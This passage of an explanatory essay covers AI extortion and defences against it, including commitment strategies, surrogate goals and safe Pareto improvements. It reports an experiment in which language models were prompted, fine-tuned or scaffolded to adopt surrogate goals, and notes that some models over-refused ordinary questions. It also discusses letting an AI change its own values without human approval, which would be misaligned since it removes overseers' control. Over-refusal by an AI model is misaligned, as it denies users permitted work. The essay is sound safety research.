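When each side's strength is secret, a peaceful settlement may not exist. Clifton cites a result by Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay that, under certain assumptions, one exists only if the losses from war are large enough. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100, and each might be strong. A strong country expects to win 70% of the time against an opponent of unknown strength, so it will accept only a deal worth at least 70 minus its losses from war. If war would bring each side losses of 20, an even split satisfies even two strong countries. With losses of only 5, a strong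 country demands 65, and no deal can give both sides that much. AI that reduced the losses from war could therefore make peace harder to reach.

This method also suits extortion less well than territorial disputes. If a simulation showed that a threatener would follow through, the target might give in and the third party would be safe. But agents would then have a reason to become the kind that always follows through, because they could get what they demand by being simulated. A very detailed simulation might also contain beings that suffer, which would defeat its purpose, whereas predicting who would win a territorial dispute doesn't need that much detail.

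### Threats against an agent that cares about everyone

Threats are more worrying when the threatener can reliably commit to carrying them out and the target cares about suffering wherever it occurs. In Forethought's example, Alice is indifferent to animals and Bob cares about them. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources for purposes he considers worthless. Whether Bob complies or refuses, he is likely to think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

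Human hostage-takers have to find and guard their victims. A threatener that could run minds on computers could create new victims, and the target could not protect them beforehand because they would not yet exist. Some German commanders spared villagers in Belarus because the commanders needed their labour, and pirates keep crews alive to sell them, but victims created only as leverage might have no other value to the threatener.

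A threatener can also make up for a target's weak concern by threatening more victims. In the earlier example, Bob counted a stranger's loss of 10,000 dollars as only 500, so he would not pay 1,000 dollars to prevent it. If Alice can do the same to three strangers, and Bob's concern adds up across them, he counts the loss as 1,500 and will pay if he is sure she means it. A threatener that can create victims at will could always increase the number it threatens.

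People who care most about others may also be the least willing to make threats. Forethought points out that they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. The threatened suffering would not happen, but they would have little left to do good with.

Such extortion works only if the target believes that the victims exist, or soon will, and that they can suffer. A threatener could exaggerate both, as ransomware gangs do when they falsely claim to have stolen files, so a sceptical target might refuse. An altruistic agent might also refuse because conceding would encourage more threats. But if it refuses because it wrongly suspects a bluff, the victims will suffer.

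### One dominant system or several

If a single AI system controlled nearly everything, it would have no serious rival to threaten or be threatened by. Clifton therefore thinks this outcome looks better at first sight for avoiding conflict, but doubts it is that simple, because scholars of international relations have long disagreed about which balance of power is safest.

The advantage also begins only once one system is dominant. The period before that could be dangerous, because a developer or government that expects a rival to pull far ahead may attack while it still can. The rival could prevent this by promising to compensate it or to limit its own growth, if it could make the promise binding.

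Opportunities for conflict grow quickly with the number of systems, since two systems form one pair and ten form 45. But if one of ten systems threatens another, the remaining eight might punish it. More systems may therefore mean both more threats and better deterrence, and which effect is larger depends on whether the onlookers can agree to act.

A dominant system could also cause suffering without threatening anyone, either on purpose or through neglect, and nobody could stop it. Forethought warns that if only a few people hold power, the right moral views are less likely to be represented among them. Hammond and colleagues count decentralisation and more evenly spread benefits among the advantages of having many systems, though their survey is mostly about the risks. For someone worried only about threats, one system looks safer, provided there is good reason to trust its goals and those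 of whoever controls it.

### What 33 cases without a nuclear attack can rule out

The closest human precedent for a threat of vast harm is a nuclear threat. Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats* lists 33 episodes in which a nuclear-armed state threatened a state without nuclear weapons, none of which led to a nuclear attack. One might conclude that nuclear-armed states that make threats almost never use their nuclear weapons.

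Thirty-three episodes without nuclear use are too few to show that the chance of use is very low. If the chance in each episode were *r*, the chance of seeing no use in 33 independent episodes would be (1 − *r*)³³. This falls to 5% when *r* is about 8.7%, so at 95% confidence the record is consistent with a rate of up to about 9%. Counting only the 27 episodes in which the target did not fully comply raises the limit to about 10.5%. Lowering the limit to 1% would require 299 episodes without nuclear use, which would take about 500 years at the pace of 1945 to 2001.

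The episodes are also not independent. Six of the failed threats by nuclear-armed states listed in *Standoffs* are South African demands that neighbouring countries stop supporting rebels, and five of those date from 1985. It would be odd to count these as six separate tests of South Africa's willingness to use nuclear weapons.

Worse, few of the 33 threats were nuclear threats. Sechser thinks only one of the six successful threats, the Soviet threat against France in 1956, can plausibly be said to have invoked nuclear weapons. If a state never suggests it will use nuclear weapons, the fact that it doesn't use them is not evidence about whether it carries out nuclear threats. The seven failed nuclear threats counted by Downes and Glaser are more relevant, but they are consistent with states carrying out up to about 35% of such threats.

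Future crises may also begin differently from past ones. Downes and Glaser argue in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* that the debate has neglected how states choose whether to enter crises. A state that can foresee a nuclear threat may stay out of the dispute, but it has no chance to do so when the weapon is new. Rapid progress in AI could produce more surprises of that kind, and Japan in 1945 is almost the only precedent in the nuclear record.

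None of this is evidence that the rate is near 9%, and it could be zero. But when the possible harm is vast, even a tiny rate can lead to more expected harm than many ordinary threats. Suppose threateners carry out 40% of 1,000 ordinary refused threats and hurt 100 people each time, for a total of 40,000 people. A single refused threat against ten billion beings, with a one in 10,000 chance of being carried out, would harm a million on average.

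Forethought makes a similar argument about resources. On some moral views, suffering counts for much more than happiness, or takes far fewer resources to produce. If each unit of resources used to carry out threats did 100 times as much harm as a well-spent unit did good, using 1% of all resources this way would cancel the good done by the other 99%.

One obvious objection is that these probabilities are guesses. In the example with ten billion victims, the single threat is the larger problem only if its chance of being carried out is at least four in a million. Showing that the rate is lower than that would take about 750,000 such threats with none carried out. Someone can therefore make the threat look overwhelming or negligible by choosing a probability that no human record could contradict. The rate may also fall as the harm grows, because graver threats attract more bluffers or provoke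 stronger opposition, so it is unsafe to choose the probability and the size of the harm separately.

This objection weakens any precise estimate, but assuming the rate is negligible is also a guess. The uncertainty is a better argument for precautions that require little sacrifice than for giving up a great deal because of one calculation. Better theory could narrow the range, but little published work exists to build on. Forethought says it has not looked deeply into the problem, and that people hesitate to publish research on threats because learning about threats can make them more likely.

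## Designing AI agents to deter threats or make them harmless

Developers could build an AI agent that never gives in to threats, one that punishes whoever makes them, or one that cannot commit to carrying out threats of its own. They could also give an agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that others can threaten without hurting anyone. These approaches affect different parts of the formula for total harm.

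| Approach | Threats made | Share refused | Harm per carried-out threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committing to refuse | Fewer, if threateners know and respond | Rises to 100% | Same |
| Punishing threateners | Fewer, if threateners expect punishment | Little direct effect | Same, plus any harm the punishment does |
| Limiting commitments | Fewer, if the limits bind threateners | May rise, because threats are less believable | Same |
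| Surrogate goals | Same or slightly more | Same | Little or none, if the threat is against the surrogate |

### Committing to refuse

An AI agent could refuse to give in to threats more reliably than a person, because its developer can build the refusal into its code and let others read the code. As described earlier, this commitment removes the reason to threaten the agent, provided that threateners know about it in advance and care about their losses.

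A threatener that hasn't heard of the commitment not to give in, or doesn't believe it, will keep making threats as before. If threateners still carry out the same share of failed threats, the commitment reduces the number carried out only if it deters a larger share of threats than used to succeed. The same is true of bans on ransom payments.

The follow-through rate may also rise. Bluffers can gain only from concessions, so they should be the first to stop, while threateners that are spiteful or profit from the harm have other reasons to continue. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 threats ended in harm. If a policy of always refusing deterred 70 of those threats, but threateners carried out 80% of the remaining 30, 24 would end in harm.

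Refusal works worst against a threatener that has already committed to carrying out its threat. The target's commitment to refuse then comes too late to deter the threat and guarantees that it ends in harm. The target could make an exception for threateners that committed first, but then every threatener would have a reason to commit early or pretend that it had. The same problem arises when an agent makes a threat by mistake, for example because it misjudged the target. A human override would let the target save the victims in such a case, but threateners who knew about the override would try to trigger it.

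The agent also has to recognise threats. Baumann warns in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that threats are quite difficult to distinguish from trade that benefits both sides. If a supplier warned that it would stop deliveries unless it was paid, an agent that refused too broadly might treat the warning as extortion.

### Punishing threateners

Punishment makes threats less profitable. If other agents take 18 from anyone who carries out a threat, the threatener's loss from following through rises from 2 to 20. A committed threatener then needs 80% of its targets to concede, and an uncommitted one has a strong reason to back down.

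If agents punish threats that are dropped as well as those that are carried out, fewer agents will make threats. But an agent that has already made a threat can no longer avoid punishment by sparing the victim.

A policy of punishment is itself a deterrent threat, and an agent may have to carry it out. Clifton describes an extreme form, "grim trigger", in which an agent responds to one betrayal by doing everything it can to make the other worse off from then on. If two agents follow this rule and can see each other's actions, neither has a reason to betray the other. But Clifton considers the rule extremely dangerous, and it has done poorly in tests of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A single error can trigger the punishment, and if the punished agent cares about others, the punisher may harm them. Clifton suggests training agents to punish in milder, more forgiving ways.

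Baumann adds that threateners might retaliate against agents that adopt a policy of refusing or punishing threats, to discourage others from doing the same. They would aim this retaliation at what the agent really cares about. Baumann doesn't think this rules out such policies, but suggests that an agent adopt a surrogate goal first, so that any retaliation also falls on the surrogate.

### Limiting what agents can commit to

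If threateners could not commit in advance to carrying out a threat, many would have no reason to do so once the target refused. Developers could try to prevent such commitments by stopping agents from building successors that must carry out a threat, or from handing control to software that nobody can cancel.

Such limits could also keep commitment races from ending in a clash. Two agents could try to avoid one by promising to withdraw their demands if these were incompatible. But DiGiovanni explains in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that each might fear the other would exploit such a promise by demanding more, and so prefer an unconditional commitment.

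Somebody has to enforce the limits. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check by watching what happens, including "disarmament", a promise not to take certain actions. But if an agent breaks such a promise to carry out a threat, others may not find out until the agent hurts someone.

Limits that prevent an agent from binding itself to a threat may also prevent it from binding itself to a peace treaty or to a policy of refusing to give in to threats. If only law-abiding agents accept these limits, they become easier targets for agents that don't.

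Clifton describes a less restrictive option, in which an agent commits to "accept this split or I will carry out my threat" instead of "give me the whole prize or I will carry out my threat". If both agents choose the same split, and it gives each more than it would expect from a contest of threats, neither has to follow through. But the method can fail if they have different ideas of a fair split, or even slightly different estimates of what each stands to gain. Clifton suggests they could commit to a longer bargaining procedure instead of a single offer.

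### How a surrogate goal works

The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann published the first essay on them a year later, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. In Baumann's example, an agent that fears death also comes to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Someone who wants the agent's money can now threaten to make the sphere rather than to kill the agent.

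In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) give a more ordinary example, in which Bob lets an AI agent run his business. A competitor, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob therefore instructs his agent to mind Alice burning $100 of her own money as much as it minds the advertisements.

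Alice can now threaten to burn the money. The agent is as likely to give in as before, so she is as likely to get what she wants. If it refuses and she follows through, she loses her 100 dollars, just as if she had paid for the advertisements, but Bob's business is unharmed.

Clifton quantifies the idea by adding a surrogate to the threat game. The target's representative is the agent that bargains on its behalf.

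| What happens | Target | Representative's goals | Threatener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative gives in to either threat | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| Representative refuses, real threat carried out | −10 | −10 | −2 |
| Representative refuses, surrogate threat carried out | 0 | −10 | −1.9 |
| No threat | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The threatener gets the same concession from either threat but loses slightly less by carrying out the surrogate one, so it should choose the surrogate. In the earlier example of 100 committed threats, 40 of which won concessions, targets lost 800. With surrogate threats, they would lose only the 200 from concessions, and the threateners' gain would rise from 80 to 86.

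A surrogate goal doesn't stop extortion. The target still gives up resources, and the threatener may use them to become more powerful. The goal removes only the harm from carried-out threats, but that is by far the largest part of the harm when the threat is to cause vast suffering.

### Getting the surrogate right

The surrogate threat has to be at least as attractive to the threatener as the real one. If burning the money cost Alice 3 instead of 1.9, she would go back to threatening the advertisements. If it cost her almost nothing, she would choose the surrogate, but many other people would also find it profitable to threaten Bob. He could then lose more through concessions than he gained from using the surrogate.

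The agent also has to care about both goals equally. Suppose it gave in to 30% of surrogate threats and 40% of real ones. A committed threatener would earn about 0.2 on average from a surrogate threat and 0.8 from a real one, and so would threaten the real goal. If the agent cared more about the surrogate than the real goal, it would give away resources that the target would rather have kept. Oesterheld and colleagues mention that having the agent give in less often to real threats would also make the surrogate more attractive to threaten. But if a threatener ignored the surrogate, the agent would refuse real threats more often than its owner wanted.

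Finally, the threatener must believe that the agent's goals have changed. If the threatener is wrong and the agent ignores the surrogate threat, it gets nothing and loses 1.9 by following through. With the numbers above, it would have to be about 98% sure that the surrogate goal was real before choosing that threat. If it lost only 1 by carrying out the surrogate threat, 75% would be enough. DiGiovanni similarly suggests giving threateners a larger advantage when they have some doubt. But a committed threatener would then break even when 17% of targets gave in, instead of 29%, so more agents might start making threats.

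Observers often infer an agent's goals from its behavior. Baumann explains in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that an agent that wants to live regularly avoids danger, but one with a good surrogate goal does nothing to prevent platinum spheres when nobody is threatening to make one, so its surrogate goal is harder to believe. The agent could prove its sincerity by wasting resources on the surrogate goal, but making its goals open to inspection would be better. Clifton suggests that it might use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of proving one fact without revealing others, to show that it has the surrogate goal without revealing how it would respond to a threat.

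The threatener may also know things the target doesn't. If it already has a weapon and would lose only 0.5 by using it, a surrogate that costs it 1.9 to threaten won't deflect the threat. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this problem. A target that doesn't know the threatener's costs has to choose between a generous surrogate, which deflects more threats but weakens its bargaining position, and a less generous one, which some threateners will ignore.

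### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, gave the idea a formal definition. The owners let representatives play a game for them and don't know how it will turn out. A new set of instructions is a safe Pareto improvement if, for every owner,

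payoff under the new instructions ≥ payoff under the original instructions

with certainty, rather than only on average. The owners don't have to agree on what would otherwise have happened, or on what a fair deal would be.

In their main example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it. If both commissions send troops, the countries fight a devastating war. The governments tell the commissions to send a political leader instead of troops, but to treat it as a war if both send one. Each government gives these instructions only if the other does too, since an unarmed country would otherwise be open to invasion. The commissions' incentives stay the same, so they should clash just as often, but without deaths.

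The proof assumes that representatives never choose an option if another is better whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is more doubtful here, because a representative that knows a clash is harmless may be more willing to risk it.

Making the clash completely harmless isn't always possible. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. The players first agree what they will do and pay each other for each combination of tokens, and then each chooses a token marked "dare" or "swerve".

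| Choices | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the incentives keep the same structure. The extra money comes from an option the second player would normally never choose, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The first player then pays the second an agreed share. If both dare, they hold a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance of a real crash, and otherwise both swerve. Removing the crash altogether would make daring safer and change how they play.

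Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested their methods on randomly generated games. When players could pay each other, safe Pareto improvements were possible much more often than with earlier methods, and they were larger.

Simulated conflict is another safe Pareto improvement, as long as both sides would otherwise have fought. It is a form of renegotiation, in which agents keep their original demands but agree on a less harmful outcome if those demands clash. In DiGiovanni's example, one agent demands half the influence over a future AI system, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. By renegotiating, they could agree to fight for control without the device.

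Even if everyone would benefit, each agent may hesitate to take part because a rival that expects a milder conflict might demand more. To prevent this, DiGiovanni proposes that an agent make the same demands as it would if the other side had not taken part. The agents might also insist on different improvements and fight over those.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives conditions under which each agent would prefer to renegotiate. Under its method, no agent ends up worse off than if it had given in completely. But the agents must commit independently of each other, have suitable beliefs about rivals that refuse to take part, and be able to check how a rival would have acted in other circumstances. DiGiovanni's agenda treats all three as subjects for further research.

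### A test with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat a surrogate threat like an ordinary one. They wrote 101 scenarios, mostly with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn an equivalent amount of the company's own money. Every scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending money on baking pineapple pizzas.

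The models needed careful instructions for the test to work. Some seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made the surrogate goal trivial to implement. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. The final instructions told them to ignore threats that did not hurt the user and to give in to believable threats of overwhelming harm.

The researchers compared four methods:

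- **Prompting:** they explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** they trained the model further on examples in which it responded to surrogate threats as it would to ordinary ones.
- **Three-step scaffolding:** a program asked the model to detect a surrogate threat, then to translate it into the matching ordinary threat, and then to respond to the translation.
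- **Scaffolding with a fine-tuned translator:** this used the same three steps, with a model trained specially for the translation.

The program ran each step in a separate conversation, so the model that made the decision never saw the surrogate threat. Otherwise it might have realised that no real harm would follow, and refused.

For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 answers and compared how often the model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often the original model gave in to the ordinary one. They also used 1,216 scenarios without a surrogate threat to check whether the model had started acting to prevent money from being burned in general.

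| Method | Match with responses to ordinary threats | Change in behaviour without a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Closest | About 9% |
| Three-step scaffolding | Close second | 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Prompting, with written reasoning | Much worse | Slightly over 5% |
| Prompting, without written reasoning | Much worse | Over 10% |

The percentages are rough conversions from squared errors. Fine-tuning and scaffolding barely changed responses to ordinary threats and had little or no effect on tests of general ability. Simple prompting made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some of those tests, mainly because it refused more questions, but did not lower GPT-4's scores. Oesterheld and colleagues favoured scaffolding because it had the fewest side effects. But it worked poorly with GPT-3.5, which refused to translate so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable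 results.

The paper appeared in April 2026, but its models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the researchers did the fine-tuning in April 2024. Current models are far more capable and would probably translate threats more accurately. They may also notice more often that a surrogate threat is harmless, which could make simple prompting less reliable.

No threatener took part, so the experiment could not test whether anyone would choose to threaten the surrogate. The model could also only give in or refuse. A real business might answer hostile advertisements with its own campaign, but it has no obvious equivalent response to someone burning money. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat, which would come much closer to showing whether surrogate goals work.

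### Threateners who want real harm

A surrogate goal offers nothing to a threatener that wants to hurt the target. With Clifton's numbers, the threatener does only 0.1 better by carrying out the surrogate threat instead of the real one, while the target loses 10 if the real threat is carried out. A threatener that values each unit of the target's loss at more than 0.01 units of its own gain will prefer the real threat, so even very mild spite defeats this surrogate.

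A more generous surrogate goal could attract mildly spiteful threateners. At a spite level of 0.1, the threatener's loss from carrying out the surrogate threat would have to be less than 1. At 0.2 or more, the threatener would have to gain from carrying it out. Reducing spite in AI systems would therefore make surrogate goals work better. Some spiteful threateners might also be satisfied with frustrating the representative, since it does mind when they burn the money.

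A threatener can also threaten both goals at once to increase the pressure. Baumann suggests a surrogate without an upper limit, such as a sphere that the agent dislikes more the larger it is. A threatener that wanted a graver threat could then threaten to create a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat. If threateners ignore the surrogate, the target is roughly as well off as before, as long as its agent still responds normally to real threats.

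### Victims who cannot adopt the goal

A hostage or a patient can't deflect a threat by adopting a surrogate goal, because the threat is meant to influence someone else, who has to adopt the goal on the victim's behalf. If Vastaamo had used an AI agent to negotiate, the agent would have needed to mind some harmless act as much as the publication of patients' notes. Uploading the notes took the extortionist almost no effort, so the harmless act would have had to be just as easy, such as uploading a file of random characters.

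The extortionist could still have threatened the patients directly. Baumann discusses a similar problem in which an agent's relatives also want it to stay alive. The threatener may prefer a death threat because it puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat to make a platinum sphere affects only the agent that objects to spheres. If five people might pay to protect a victim, and each independently has an 80% chance of having a suitable surrogate goal, the chance that all five have one is 33%. The relatives could adopt matching surrogate goals, but they would have to agree on them.

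Surrogate goals may be better suited to threats to create new suffering minds. If only one powerful agent cares enough about those minds to give up resources for them, only that agent needs a surrogate goal.

### Keeping the option open

Advanced AI systems might adopt safe Pareto improvements without any help, since all sides benefit. DiGiovanni thinks they probably will, but that earlier decisions could prevent it. For example, developers might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni proposes an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot reach any humans. Developers may reasonably hesitate, because a system with bad goals could misuse the exception.

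The order of decisions may matter too. If an agent makes its bargaining commitments before adopting a surrogate goal, it may take more risks because it knows that real harm is unlikely. Rivals could then refuse to cooperate with it. If it adopts the surrogate goal first, it will already care about threats against that goal when it makes its later decisions.

After adopting one surrogate, the agent might want a second to protect the first. Clifton warns that each new surrogate has to be slightly more attractive to threaten than the last, so the agent could end up giving away much more than it would with only one. To avoid this, Baumann proposes that the agent commit to making no further changes to its goals. But a strict commitment could prevent it from correcting a badly chosen surrogate.

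The Center on Long-Term Risk's current agenda, published in April 2026, is mainly about keeping open the option of using safe Pareto improvements. Its researchers plan to test whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, study which early decisions could rule out safe Pareto improvements, and prepare to hand some of the research to AI systems. DiGiovanni has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, even when given substantial background material. The Center asks AI companies to preserve the option where this takes little effort, rather than to build surrogate goals into their systems now.

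### Research that could help threateners

An agent that can prove it has a surrogate goal may also be able to prove that it will carry out a threat, so research on inspecting code and making binding commitments could help threateners. DiGiovanni wants researchers to favour commitments that support cooperation, but the same methods may also support threats.

In the earlier example, better commitment technology raised the number of threats that ended in harm from six to 15. Surrogate goals would have to deflect more than nine of those 15 for third parties to be better off than without the technology. If threateners adopted the technology years before targets adopted surrogate goals, third parties would be worse off in the meantime. It would be safer to study how targets should respond, as Oesterheld and colleagues did, before improving tools that make every kind of commitment more believable.
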